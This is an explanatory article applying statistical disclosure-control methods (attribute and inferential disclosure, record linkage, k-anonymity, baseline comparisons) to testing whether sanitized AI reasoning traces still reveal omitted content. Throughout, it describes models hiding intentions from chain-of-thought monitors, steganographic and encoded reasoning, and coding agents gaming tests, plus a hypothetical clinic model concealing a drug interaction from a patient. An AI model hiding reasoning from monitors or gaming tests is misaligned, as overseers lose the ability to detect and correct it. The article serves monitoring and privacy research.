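# Recovering omitted information from sanitized AI reasoning traces

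## Reasoning traces, sanitization and the meaning of disclosure

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes while it works towards an answer. Developers and their customers sometimes want to keep content such as a patient's name or a firm's source code out of the trace. They edit the trace afterwards, or they instruct or train the model to leave the content out. Any of these steps is called sanitization, and the unsanitized version is called the raw trace.

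Sanitization can fail in two ways. A reader may be able to work out the missing fact from the remaining text, and the model may still use a fact that has been removed from its trace. Statistical offices have studied the first problem since the 1970s. Before they publish survey or census data, they check whether an outsider could use it to learn something confidential about a particular person. The vocabulary of their field, statistical disclosure control, fits reasoning traces fairly well.

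### What a trace is for

A reasoning model such as OpenAI's GPT‑5 Thinking writes a trace before its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this helps. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which process each token (a word or part of a word) through a fixed stack of layers. Information only moves up the stack, so to use a late layer's result in an early layer, the model has to write it out as a token and read that token at the next step. The trace therefore works as memory, and any long enough chain of step-by-step reasoning must pass through it. On easier tasks the model could do without the trace and reasons in writing only because it tends to.

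Developers of reasoning models have mostly rewarded the final answer rather than the trace, so a trace can contain things that training has removed from answers. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack", or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". This makes traces useful to a monitor, a person or model that reads them to detect unwanted behaviour. OpenAI points out that people cannot practically review more than 10,000 lines of complex code from a model that programs better than they do. Reading the reasoning behind the code takes less effort, and according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) it can catch far more than watching actions and outputs alone. Traces are still incomplete records, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that they will become harder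 to monitor as models improve.

### Why and how people sanitize traces

Privacy is the most familiar reason for sanitizing traces. A model that summarizes medical letters tends to repeat names and diagnoses in its trace. Developers also want to protect trade secrets, since a trace may quote a customer's confidential documents, and a rival can train its own model on the raw traces of a better one. Some developers want text that is fit to show. Korbak and colleagues warn that developers who display traces to users will come under pressure to make them "look safe", for legal and reputational reasons. A developer may also try to stop a model from cheating by penalizing any mention of cheating in its trace. This assumes that the trace causes the behaviour, when it may only be a record of it.

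Editing a trace after the model has done its reasoning is the mildest method, because it doesn't change how the model reached its answer. When Anthropic introduced extended thinking in its Claude models, it showed users the raw trace and listed trust among the benefits. According to its developer documentation, users now see only Anthropic's summary of the reasoning, or nothing. The customer's software also receives an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which it sends back unchanged in longer conversations. In the consumer product, Anthropic sometimes cuts the displayed thinking short because its safety systems have flagged the content.

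An instruction can sanitize a trace before the model writes it. For example, a hospital might add a line to its prompt telling the model never to write a patient's diagnosis in its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were bad at obeying such instructions. The title calls this good because a model that cannot control its trace cannot easily hide things from someone monitoring it. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on model-generated data can both increase this control. Sanitizing by instruction will therefore probably become more reliable, while monitoring will probably become less reliable.

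Training sanitizes traces most deeply because it changes what the model writes in the first place. Suppose a model has to keep track of coin flips, and the developer deducts reward whenever "heads" or "tails" appears in its trace. The words will disappear, but the model still has to know which side is up. Intentions can be hidden in the same way. According to *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalizing "bad thoughts" led models to write harmless-looking traces while they continued to misbehave. Developers can also apply this kind of pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes training runs at OpenAI in which the models that assigned scores could see the traces, and adds that Anthropic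 has made the same mistake.

### Disclosure in a table of people

Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, describe the aim of the discipline as reducing disclosure risk to an acceptable level while releasing as much information as possible. Shlomo (2021), in *Statistical Disclosure Control and Developments in Formal Privacy*, quotes an early formal account of disclosure by the statistician Tore Dalenius. His 1977 account holds that a published statistic should not let an unauthorized party learn anything about an individual that the party could not have learned without it. A release therefore does not disclose a fact that an attacker could have guessed anyway. Similarly, if an attacker already holds a prompt naming the patient's illness, "recovering" the illness from the trace does not show that the trace disclosed it.

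Statisticians call the attacker an intruder. This hypothetical intruder holds the released data and some auxiliary information from elsewhere, such as an electoral register or personal acquaintance with a neighbour. Statistical offices always delete direct identifiers (names, addresses, passport numbers) first, but the indirect clues that remain, called quasi-identifiers, are often enough in combination to pick someone out. *Measuring Risk*, part of an online guide to disclosure control, gives the example of a record for a married boy of 14, where sex, age or marital status alone would not identify anyone.

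The same guide has a table of ten survey respondents, which appears below with an invented column of diagnoses added.

| No. | Residence | Gender | Education | Work | Diagnosis (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urban | Female | Secondary incomplete | Employed | Asthma |
| 2 | Urban | Female | Secondary incomplete | Employed | None |
| 3 | Urban | Female | Primary incomplete | Outside labour force | Diabetes |
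| 4 | Urban | Male | Secondary complete | Employed | Hepatitis |
| 5 | Rural | Female | Secondary complete | Unemployed | None |
| 6 | Urban | Male | Secondary complete | Employed | Hepatitis |
| 7 | Urban | Female | Primary complete | Outside labour force | Diabetes |
| 8 | Urban | Male | Post-secondary | Unemployed | None |
| 9 | Urban | Female | Secondary incomplete | Outside labour force | Diabetes |
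| 10 | Urban | Female | Secondary incomplete | Outside labour force | None |

**Identity disclosure** happens when the intruder links a known person to a record. An intruder who knows that an unemployed neighbour in the countryside took part in the survey can identify her as number 5 and read the rest of her row. Without knowing that she took part, the intruder would have only a weak match, because the survey's weights imply that about 186 people in the population share her combination of characteristics.

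**Attribute disclosure** happens when the intruder learns a new fact about someone, even without finding the right row. For example, the intruder may know that an employed man in the city who finished secondary school answered the survey. He could be number 4 or number 6, but both have hepatitis, so the intruder learns his diagnosis.

**Inferential disclosure** is a matter of degree: the released data let the intruder estimate a fact more accurately than before. Three of the four women outside the labour force have diabetes. An intruder who had assumed a general rate of three in ten would now put the chance much higher for any such woman, including one who never took part in the survey. (Ten people are far too few for a real estimate, of course.)

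### The same three on a trace

Suppose a clinic asks a model which cholesterol drug to prescribe to a patient with HIV, and an editor removes her name and diagnosis from the trace. The remaining text might read, "The patient is 61 and plays the organ at the cathedral. Her current medicines rule out simvastatin, so pravastatin is safer."

Anyone who knows the cathedral can identify her from this indirect clue, which is identity disclosure. If the editor had also missed a remark that her antiretroviral treatment was keeping the virus undetectable, a reader would learn her diagnosis too, which is attribute disclosure. From the sentence about simvastatin alone, the reader can only infer the diagnosis. Several HIV drugs interact dangerously with simvastatin, but some antibiotics and antifungals do too, so the sentence makes HIV more likely but not certain.

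Statistical offices mostly disregard inferential disclosure. Hundepool and colleagues list only the other two kinds. *Measuring Risk* gives two reasons for not treating inference as disclosure when an office releases individual records: researchers need the data to make inferences, and these inferences predict groups much better than they predict individuals. Neither reason applies well to reasoning traces. A trace usually concerns one case, and its details are there because they bear on that case. A model that writes "her current medicines rule out simvastatin" is using information about her medicines, not a population average. Inferential disclosure is therefore likely to be the main problem for traces.

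Disclosure concepts from survey data apply less well when the omitted content is an intention. If a coding agent decides to tamper with the tests that check its work, and its trace omits this, there is no survey respondent to identify. The closest equivalent to identity disclosure is matching the trace to the task or raw trace it came from. Disclosure by inference is easier to apply, because a stray remark that the checker only looks at the last line of output would make a monitor suspicious.

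### Where omitted content can go

Suppose the clinic instructs or trains its model never to write the diagnosis, and the word "HIV" no longer appears in the traces. Four things could have happened to the content.

1. It is gone. The trace carries no remnant of the diagnosis and the model has stopped taking it into account, perhaps recommending simvastatin as a result.
2. A reader can infer it from the plain meaning of what remains, as with the sentence about drug interactions.
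3. The model has encoded it. Suppose the model has come to write "overall" for patients with HIV and "in general" for everyone else, and relies on that choice of phrase when it picks the drug.
4. The reasoning has become internalized. The trace offers generic remarks about diet, while the network takes the diagnosis from the prompt and works out the right drug in its own computations.

If someone edited the copy afterwards, the first possibility means only that the copy retains none of the omitted information. The model worked from the raw trace, and the later editing cannot have led it to write in code.

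Liu and colleagues call reasoning encoded when the model's progress towards its answer depends on conventions that go beyond the normal meaning of the text. Odd wording alone does not qualify. The convention may involve vocabulary, for instance an innocuous function word that always stands for an arithmetic operation, or it may involve punctuation, spacing or capital letters. The model needs the text to reach the answer, but a monitor who reads it as ordinary prose will miss what it contributes. To produce a clear case, Liu and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 worked examples per task in which the numerals and key terms had been replaced using a fixed codebook.

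Some encoded reasoning looks strange, and a monitor who sees a page of unfamiliar symbols at least knows that something is unusual. Steganographic reasoning is encoded reasoning that also passes for innocent text about something else, as the clinic model's "overall" would. Some papers use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters because steganographic reasoning gives a monitor no obvious cue to look for a hidden message.

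In internalized reasoning, the words in the trace do not affect the answer. Liu and colleagues also produced an example of this by training a model to answer questions about binary strings while writing out reasoning about calendar dates. They cite Pfau and colleagues (2024), whose models maintained their performance when rows of dots replaced the trace. The dots carry no content, but each extra token gives the network another round of computation. Post-hoc reasoning is a related case, in which the answer is fixed before the trace begins or early in it, and the rest of the trace justifies that answer.

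Recovery alone cannot distinguish plain inference from encoding. An attacker might study a thousand of the clinic's traces with known diagnoses and then guess new patients' diagnoses correctly nine times in ten. The attacker may have used pharmacology to infer the diagnoses, or may have noticed that the word "overall" tends to appear with one group of patients. Either way, the result shows that the traces carry the information, but not how they carry it or whether the model uses it. "Overall" could be an accident of style that plays no part in choosing the drug, in which case the attacker has found a leak but no encoded reasoning.

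The first and last possibilities are just as hard to tell apart from the text, since neither leaves anything there to find. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways monitoring can fail: the trace lacks the information, the trace contains it in a form that readers cannot easily understand, or the trace states it clearly but the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion. The paper treats the first failure as especially serious because a trace that adds nothing to the prompt cannot help any monitor, however capable.

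### Two readers with opposite aims

A privacy officer and a safety monitor could run the same recovery test on the same traces, but the officer would hope the attacker fails, while the monitor, who is in effect the attacker, would hope to succeed.

Statistical offices rarely face this conflict this sharply. Hundepool and colleagues describe the offices' task as a trade-off between risk and usefulness, in which an office sets the highest risk it will tolerate and then keeps the data as useful as it can. This works because legitimate users of a census want totals and correlations, not one person's diagnosis. A safety monitor, by contrast, has to determine whether a particular agent meant to tamper with the tests on a particular run.

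A monitor and a privacy officer often care about different facts, so a good edit can remove the patient's name and leave the agent's plan. Editing is harder when the same words reveal both private information and the agent's reasoning. If a clinic's model decides to hide a drug interaction from a patient because of her HIV status, the monitor needs the diagnosis to understand what the model did, but the privacy officer has good reason to remove it.

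## Setting up the test: the omitted content, the attacker and the comparison traces

The privacy officer and the safety monitor need to prepare in the same way before attacking a trace. An 85% recovery rate for the omitted content could mean a serious leak or no leak at all, depending on how the tester worded the question, what information the attacker already had, and how often the same attacker would have been right without reading the trace.

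### A question with a checkable answer

A question like "Does this patient have HIV?" can be scored because somebody can look up the answer, whereas "Does the trace give away the patient's condition?" is too vague. *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2022) presents Anonymeter, a tool that takes this approach to testing synthetic data, meaning artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones. Every attack must produce definite guesses, such as that exactly one person in the original data is male, 65 and living in a given postal district, and each guess is scored as right or wrong.

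The tester also has to decide in advance how exact an answer must be to count as correct. An attacker who answers "some chronic infection" has learned something about the patient, and a tester who sets the standard afterwards could easily mark that answer correct or incorrect to get the result they prefer.

Intentions are harder, because there is no equivalent of a medical record to check whether a coding agent noticed that its tests could be gamed. One option is to count the agent as having noticed if it wrote, before its first edit, that a wrong program could pass. Two engineers can then read the raw traces and label each run. This works when the sanitized traces are edited copies of the raw ones. It fails when the model itself leaves such remarks out because of an instruction or its training, since that run has no raw trace, and a second run without the instruction may go differently.

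The tester can plant the fact for such a model. In half of the runs, the agent opens a file showing that the checker reads only the last line of output. The question is then whether the agent in a given run saw that file, which the tester knows for certain. This question is narrower, because a model can read a file without understanding what it implies.

Statistical offices sometimes have staff act as intruders. In *The future of statistical disclosure control*, Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer (2018) put verification at the end of such a test, after the matcher has settled on a final list, and often have another person or organization do it. One test they cite spent about three person-months gathering information on 100 people, which discourages second attempts. When the attacker is a language model, a second attempt takes almost no effort. Hiding the answers from the tester therefore matters even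 more, because a tester who can see them may keep rewording the attack until the score looks right.

### What the attacker holds

A tester should state what the attacker has besides a general education. Four cases cover most situations.

| The attacker holds | Who this could be | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The trace alone | Someone who finds a leaked log | Inference from general knowledge |
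| The trace and the prompt | A safety monitor, or the customer's own engineer | Comparing what the model was told with what it wrote |
| Many traces from one model | A company that stores logs | Learning the model's habits, such as a phrase that goes with one diagnosis |
| The model itself | Its developer, or anyone if the weights are public | Running the prompt with and without the suspected fact and checking which version makes the trace more likely |

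When the clinic's prompt names the diagnosis, the tester can redact it and give the attacker the rest of the prompt. *Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (Shlomo, 2018) describes a similar worst case, in which the attacker has complete information about everyone in a database except one person. When the omitted content is an agent's private intention, the tester doesn't need to redact it because the prompt never contained it.

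Testing only the best-informed attacker does not cover everyone else, as Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) explain in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*. Suppose a statistical office considers only an attacker like Amazon, which already knows the addresses and purchases of much of the population. The office could conclude that publishing survey participants' addresses and spending is harmless, although a nosy neighbour would learn a great deal. Similarly, a hospital that tests only its own doctors will find that they learn nothing new about their patients from the traces, even if an outsider could.

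Jarmin and colleagues also want the assessment to allow for an attacker who knows how the protection works. For traces, that means giving the attacker the redaction rule or the instruction given to the model. If the clinic's editor blanks out only stigmatized diagnoses, anyone who knows the rule can tell that a blank hides a stigmatized diagnosis.

An intruder seldom knows who took part in a survey, which gives survey data a protection that traces may lack. Skinner, in *Statistical Disclosure Control for Survey Data*, urges agencies to keep this knowledge of who took part, or "response knowledge", from outsiders. The equivalent for traces is knowing that a given trace concerns a given patient, or that the model had anything to omit at all. A monitor who is told that an agent hid something in a particular run has a much easier job than one searching through ten thousand ordinary runs.

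### From data tables to traces

A file of survey records is a grid with one row per respondent and one column per attribute. The usual classification of its parts applies to traces roughly as follows.

| Data table | Set of traces | Clinic | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | One run, with its prompt, trace and answer | One consultation | One bug to fix |
| Direct identifier | A name or number that points to one person or task | The patient's name | The project's name |
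| Key variable (quasi-identifier) | A remaining detail that also appears in a source the attacker has | Playing the cathedral organ | An odd function name |
| Sensitive attribute | The omitted content | HIV | Having noticed the flaw in the tests |

The row for key variables is the weakest in this table. *Measuring Risk* acknowledges that any variable could be one in practice, but an office can at least go through its columns and check where else each one appears. A trace has no columns to check, and nobody writing a redaction rule for a clinic would think to list church music. One phrase can also have two roles: the remark about simvastatin hints at the diagnosis and might also let someone match the patient to a pharmacy's records.

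There is no register of the population either. In the simplest case, the chance that a match is correct is one divided by the number of people in the population who share the record's combination of key variables. Skinner notes that agencies generally don't know this number for a survey, but can estimate it because they know how they drew the sample. A clinic's traces weren't sampled from a list of all possible traces, so the tester has to name a pool of candidate patients or prompts, and the measured risk will depend on the pool's size.

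Rows in a survey file usually stand for different people, whereas one patient may produce a dozen traces over a year. Each trace could be harmless alone but revealing when combined with the others, and a test on single traces will miss this. Jarmin and colleagues describe the same problem with official statistics, where an office may judge two releases safe separately and then find that together they expose someone.

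The mapping fails most seriously over who reads the text. A model rereads its trace as it writes each new word, whereas a survey respondent doesn't record answers in order to consult them later in the survey. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) contrasts databases with encrypted messages. The recipient of a message has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, but a database's legitimate user and its attacker are the same person with the same abilities. A trace could be closer to the encrypted message, with the model as both sender and recipient. If so, an outsider's failure to recover the content is weak evidence about what the model can get from the same words. Researchers call the improvement that a text gives a particular class of readers its usable information.

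### Does a correct inference count as disclosure?

An attacker who correctly guesses HIV may have relied on knowing what sort of patients the clinic treats. Statisticians have argued for nearly fifty years about whether such a guess counts as disclosure. By Dalenius's standard it does not, because the attacker could have made the same guess without the trace. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) adopted a formal definition he had developed. It also conceded that any table about a population is likely to narrow the uncertainty about its members, and that removing all risk would drastically reduce what agencies publish.

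Dwork and Naor later proved that no useful database can meet Dalenius's standard against every possible attacker. They give the example of a table of women's average heights by nationality. An attacker who knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the table to work out her exact height, even if she isn't in the database. The proof compares an attacker who can query the data with a "simulator" that has the same auxiliary information but no access to the data. For any useful release, some piece of auxiliary information creates a large gap between what the two can learn. Dwork and Naor accept that such an attacker is arguably contrived, and conclude that a guarantee has to be relative. Differential privacy, the standard they defend, requires every output to be about as likely whether or not a given person's record is in the data.

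When the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, Kenny and colleagues used the protected data to predict the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate as those made with the 2010 data, and the researchers concluded that the new system might not protect everyone. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues replied that the system had worked as intended. Research has shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr. S smokes can infer that he is at higher risk. Calling that inference a violation of his privacy, they argued, would "define science to be a privacy attack". *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) adds that an agency trying to limit all such inferences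 would also have to withhold general knowledge.

According to *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance* (2022), however, a main reason for the new system was to stop people from inferring an individual's race, so accurate predictions of race are a risk whatever their source. Shlomo treats inferential disclosure as a general category that includes identity and attribute disclosure, and warns that it can harm people who never took part. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer call the line between attribute and inferential disclosure "a false distinction", since every attribution carries some chance of error.

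Part of the disagreement is about which measure of risk to report. Hotz, Bollinger and colleagues (2024), in *The key role of absolute risk in the disclosure risk assessment*, defend absolute risk, the probability that an intruder learns the fact. Its supporters compare it to a patient's chance of dying within some number of months, which any patient would want to know. Jarmin and colleagues answer that doctors choose a treatment by how much it changes that chance. Their example is Montana, where 89% of the population was "White Alone" in 2010. Guessing that a Montanan is white will be right about 89% of the time, and a statistical office that treated this as a threat would have to suppress the state's figures. *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (2025) likewise says that an ideal system should separate inferences based on broad social information from those based on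 leakage from the person's own record.

The dispute is easier to settle for traces. In the height and smoking examples, the published data supply the general fact and the attacker already knows the particular one. The reader of a trace usually already knows the general facts, such as the pharmacology, and learns from the trace that this patient can't take simvastatin. Subtracting everything that depends on general knowledge would therefore hide real leaks. The tester should subtract only what the reader could have worked out without the trace, and can measure that by giving the same reader only the prompt. The reader's answer is the baseline guess.

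Skipping this step has misled people before. The Census Bureau argued for its new system partly by rebuilding individual records from the tables it had published for 2010. Ruggles and Van Riper then simulated a random reconstruction from national statistics, which did roughly as well, according to *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022). The note also predicts people's race by naming the majority race of their census block, and calls this a "simple inference non-attack" because the tables exist to support such inferences.

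### Raw, sanitized and control traces

Besides the sanitized traces, the tester needs raw traces to measure how well the reader does when nothing is missing. If the reader fails on the raw traces, its failure on sanitized ones is not evidence that the sanitization worked.

The tester also needs control traces from runs in which the model was never given the omitted content. For the clinic, the tester runs the model twice on each patient, once with the diagnosis in the prompt and once without it. The attacker doesn't see the diagnosis and has to guess it from each trace. Jarmin and colleagues call this a counterfactual comparison, between the actual world and one in which the person's data was never included. They prefer it to both absolute risk and a simple before-and-after comparison of the attacker's beliefs.

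Anonymeter applies this idea to synthetic data. Giomi and colleagues hold back some real records when they train the model that generates the data, then attack both the training records and the held-back ones. Suppose the attacker is right about 90 of 100 training records and 80 of 100 held-back ones. The synthetic data cannot have leaked the held-back records, so general patterns explain 80 of the successes on training records, and the other 10 indicate leakage. A perfect attacker would be right about all 100 training records, 20 more than general patterns explain, so Giomi and colleagues would report a risk of 10/20, or 0.5.

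A control trace shows how much the reader can learn from a trace when nothing has been omitted, which the baseline guess doesn't measure. A capable model that was never told the diagnosis may work out from the drug list that the patient probably has HIV, and its trace will then help the reader guess the diagnosis. A tester who compared the sanitized trace only with the prompt would count this help as a failure of sanitization. For the coding agent, suitable controls are the same tasks with a sound checker. If the reader is just as likely to claim that the agent noticed a flaw in those runs, it is probably reacting to ordinary caution about tests.

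### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a coding agent works on tasks whose tests a wrong program could pass. The agent notices this flaw in some runs but not in others. An editor then deletes every remark about the flaw from copies of the traces. A second model reads the edited copies and predicts, for each run, whether the agent noticed the flaw. All the figures here are invented.

| The reader sees | Correct answers | Gain over the prompt alone |
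|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 70% | none |
| Prompt and sanitized trace | 85% | 15 points |
| Prompt and raw trace | 95% | 25 points |

The reader reaches 70% from the prompt alone because some prompts include the test script with its flaw visible, which makes noticing the flaw more likely. The raw trace adds 25 points and the sanitized trace adds 15, so the sanitized trace retains 60% (15/25) of the raw trace's gain.

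This figure depends heavily on the baseline. Dividing 85 by 95 would suggest that 89% of the information survives. Subtracting the 50% chance rate from both scores gives 35/45, or 78%. Neither calculation accounts for the prompt, which alone lets the reader answer correctly 70% of the time.

Applying the Anonymeter formula to the same figures, with the prompt-only score as the baseline, gives 15/30, or 50%, because the formula divides by the distance from 70% to a perfect score. This result shows how close the sanitized trace brings an attacker to certainty, which a patient would care about. The 60% figure measures the editor's work against the raw trace. It can mislead when the raw trace adds little. For example, scores of 70%, 73% and 75% also give 60%, although the sanitized trace adds only three points to the attacker's score. A tester should report the three scores along with the share.

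The share is imprecise when the sample is small. With 100 runs, the 95% Wilson score interval, which Giomi and colleagues use, runs from 60% to 78% for the prompt-only score and from 77% to 91% for the score with the sanitized trace. These ranges overlap slightly, so a careful tester would want several hundred runs before reporting a share.

The baseline reader must also have everything the attacker has except the trace under test. An attacker who has studied a thousand other traces may know that this agent notices flawed tests in most runs of a certain kind. That knowledge would raise the baseline above 70%, and crediting it to the trace would overstate the leak. Offices that publish business statistics use a similar rule, which Skinner describes as the prior-posterior rule. The agency assumes that firms can already estimate a competitor's figure to within q%, and treats a total as sensitive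 if publishing it would let one of them estimate that figure to within p%.

### How the set-up goes wrong

A language model used as the attacker may have been trained on the source. If the case comes from a published medical report or a well-known programming exercise, the attacker may recognize it from a stray detail and recall the rest. This is a risk for the privacy officer, since real attackers can use the same models, but it is a false positive in a test of whether the trace itself carries the content. Testers can write new cases or change the fact before the run. If they change hepatitis in the original report to HIV in the prompt and the attacker still answers hepatitis, it is working from memory.

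The wording of the attack can also give away the answer. "Find the evidence that this agent planned to cheat" encourages the reader to say yes, and a reader that always says yes will be right about every run in which the agent planned to cheat. Asking the reader to choose between HIV and hepatitis rules out every other disease. The wording should therefore be the same for raw, sanitized and control traces and for the prompt-only reader, so that any hint helps them all equally. The sanitizer can leave hints too. If it marks each deletion with "[removed]" and the controls never went through it, the attacker can tell the two sets apart by looking for brackets.

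Controls that differ in length or topic cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. If the tester takes controls from easier tasks, their traces will be shorter, and the attacker can do well by learning that long traces mean the agent noticed something. Giomi and colleagues had a related problem when their control set was smaller than their training set. The number of people who stand out as unique depends on the number of records, so they had to fit a correction. It is better to change only the fact in question and keep the task the same. The benchmark RevLeakBench uses matched controls.

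However, if traces run longer because the agent spent time thinking about the flaw, the extra length is itself a leak, and matching the controls by length would hide it. A tester can check for this by giving one reader only the word count. If that reader beats the baseline on traces from identical tasks, the length reveals some of the omitted information.

An attack can also be too weak to measure risk. Giomi and colleagues discard as void any Anonymeter attack that does no better than random guessing, because counting it would make a badly designed attack look like evidence of no risk. The same caution applies to a reader that scores 65% with the sanitized trace and 70% without it. The reader may be poor, or the trace may have misled it, and its score on the raw traces will help to show which.

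## Linking sanitized traces to their sources and measuring the risk

To recover information removed from a record, an attacker can look for the record's source and read the information there. If only one customer of a nearby pharmacy fits the clinic's edited trace, an attacker with the pharmacy's file can see which drugs she takes, even if the trace no longer hints at them. Statisticians call the matching step record linkage, and many of their measures of disclosure risk estimate how often it would succeed.

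### Matching records

The simplest method is exact matching. The attacker picks key variables that appear in both files, such as age, sex and district, and links two records when their values are the same for every one. A single typing error or difference in wording makes the attacker miss a true link. For example, "organist" in a trace won't match "church musician" in a directory.

Probabilistic matching tolerates such errors. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) gave the method its standard form. It compares two records field by field. For each field, m is the probability that the values agree when both records describe the same person, and u is the probability that they agree when the records describe different people. A field that agrees gets the weight log(m/u), and one that disagrees gets log((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. A missing value counts as zero.

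Suppose an attacker has the social media profiles of 10,000 local people and knows that the patient is one of them. The figures below are invented.

| Clue in the trace | m | u | m/u | Weight (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Aged 61 | 0.9 | 0.015 | 60 | 5.9 |
| Plays a church organ | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 10.0 |

Before any comparison, the odds that a given profile is hers are 1 to 9,999. If the profile matches all three clues, the odds rise by a factor of 2 × 60 × 1,000, to about 12 to 1, or a probability of 92%. If the attacker had only her age and sex, a match would give a probability of about 1%. Playing the organ raises the odds most because so few people do it, even though the attacker expects only half of organists to mention it in their profiles.

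Fellegi and Sunter then set two thresholds. Pairs that score above the upper one are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and a person examines those in between. They proved that this rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided for any two chosen error rates. They also addressed the number of comparisons. Two files of 100,000 records make ten billion pairs, so in practice the matcher sorts both files into blocks, for instance by surname, and compares records only within a block.

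Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent once we know whether the records match. Traces often violate this assumption. "She can't take simvastatin" and "pravastatin is safer" both follow from the same fact about her medicines, and an attacker who counts them as two clues will be overconfident.

Another method links each record to its nearest neighbour in the other file. The handbook chapter *Microdata* calls this distance-based linkage and warns that choosing a suitable distance is hard, especially for categories. For example, it isn't obvious how far apart "organist" and "choirmaster" should be. For prose, an attacker can measure distance with text embeddings, without defining any fields. An embedding model turns a passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "organist" and "church musician" end up close together. However,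 a similarity score is not a probability, and it doesn't show which clue produced the match. The method also returns a nearest neighbour even when the true source isn't in the pool.

### What a trace can link to

Unlike a survey record, which comes from a person, a trace has several sources, and an attacker may be looking for any of them.

| Source | What the attacker would match | What a correct link gives |
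|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The trace's topic and details, by embeddings, against a list of candidate prompts | Whatever the user told the model |
| User | Personal details, by weights or by searching the web | A name, and whatever else the attacker has on that person |
| Run | File names, error messages and times, exactly, against a project's change history | What the agent actually did |
| Raw trace | The wording that survived editing, by embeddings or shared phrases | The deleted text |

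Linking sanitized traces to the raw traces is a useful test for the developer, even though anyone who holds the raw traces can read them directly. Statistical offices do much the same when they link a protected file back to the original and report the share of correct links as the disclosure risk. The original file stands in for the best outside source an intruder could have.

There is little published work on linking reasoning traces themselves to their sources. *Federation over Text* (2026) comes closest. It presents a system in which agents share insights by uploading reasoning traces to a server, and tests whether the server could reconstruct the original prompts. One part of the attack classified each prompt as a direct request, a role-based instruction or a prompt with examples or background, and the other guessed its wording. No result exceeded 60% similarity, the threshold for success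 in earlier work. The traces also shared almost no wording with the users' questions.

This is mildly reassuring at best. Reconstructing a prompt from scratch is much harder than picking it from a list, and a guess that is 40% similar to the original could easily be closer to it than to any of 200 alternatives. The classifier also did worse than random guessing, which suggests the attack was weak, and Giomi and colleagues would have discarded that part of the test.

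### From class sizes to risk

If the key variables are fixed, the risk can be calculated without running an attack. Records with the same combination of key values form a class. If F people in the population belong to a class, a match is correct with probability 1/F, and *Microdata* sums these probabilities over the records in the file to get the expected number of correct links.

Suppose a clinic has 200 sanitized traces, one for each of its 200 patients, and the attacker has the full patient list. Fifty traces have a combination of age band, sex and occupation that no other trace shares. The other 150 fall into 30 classes of five.

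| Traces | Class size | Chance of a correct link | Expected correct links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100% | 50 |
| 150 | 5 | 20% | 30 |
| 200 in total | | 40% on average | 80 |

Assigning the 200 traces to the 200 patients at random would produce one correct link on average, so the attacker should get 80 times as many as by random guessing. When the traces cover the whole pool, the attacker's expected number of correct links always equals the number of classes, here 50 + 30. If the clinic had 2,000 patients instead and every class were ten times as large, the attacker would expect only 8 correct links among the same 200 traces, and random guessing would produce 0.1 on average.

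A quarter of the patients in this file are certain to be found and the rest have a one in five chance, so no patient's risk equals the 40% average. Offices often set a minimum class size for this reason. A file is k-anonymous if every class contains at least k records. The clinic's file is only 1-anonymous. If an editor coarsened the occupations so that the 50 unique traces formed ten classes of five, the file would be 5-anonymous and the expected number of links would fall from 80 to 40.

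k-anonymity limits identity disclosure but not attribute disclosure. If all five patients in a class have HIV, the attacker still learns the diagnosis, as with the two men with hepatitis in the survey table. Several traces from one patient also weaken the protection. *Microdata* treats a similar problem for households, where finding one member can expose the others. A patient with twelve traces, each with an independent 5% chance of a correct link, has a 46% chance that the attacker links at least one.

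Usually the attacker's file covers only a sample of the population, so a record that is unique in the file may also match people outside it. Elamir and Skinner (2006), in *Record Level Measures of Disclosure Risk for Survey Microdata*, estimate the probability that a unique match is correct. This is the expected value of 1/F, where F is the number of people in the population with the same combination of characteristics. Under their simplest model it equals (1 − e^−x)/x, where x is the expected number of those people outside the sample. The probability is 91% when x is 0.2, 63% when x is 1 and 20% when x is 5. They estimate x from how common each characteristic is, so a rare occupation combined with a rare marital status gives a small x and a high risk.

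To test this, Elamir and Skinner built an artificial population of 33,142 people from a British household survey and drew a sample of 2,500. Their key variables were sex, marital status, economic status, socio-economic group and age band. In the sample, 370 people had a unique combination of these values, but only 59 of them were also unique in the population. Counting only those 59 would understate the risk, because someone who shares a combination with one other person can still be matched correctly half the time. On average, a match for one of the 370 would be correct 31% of the time.

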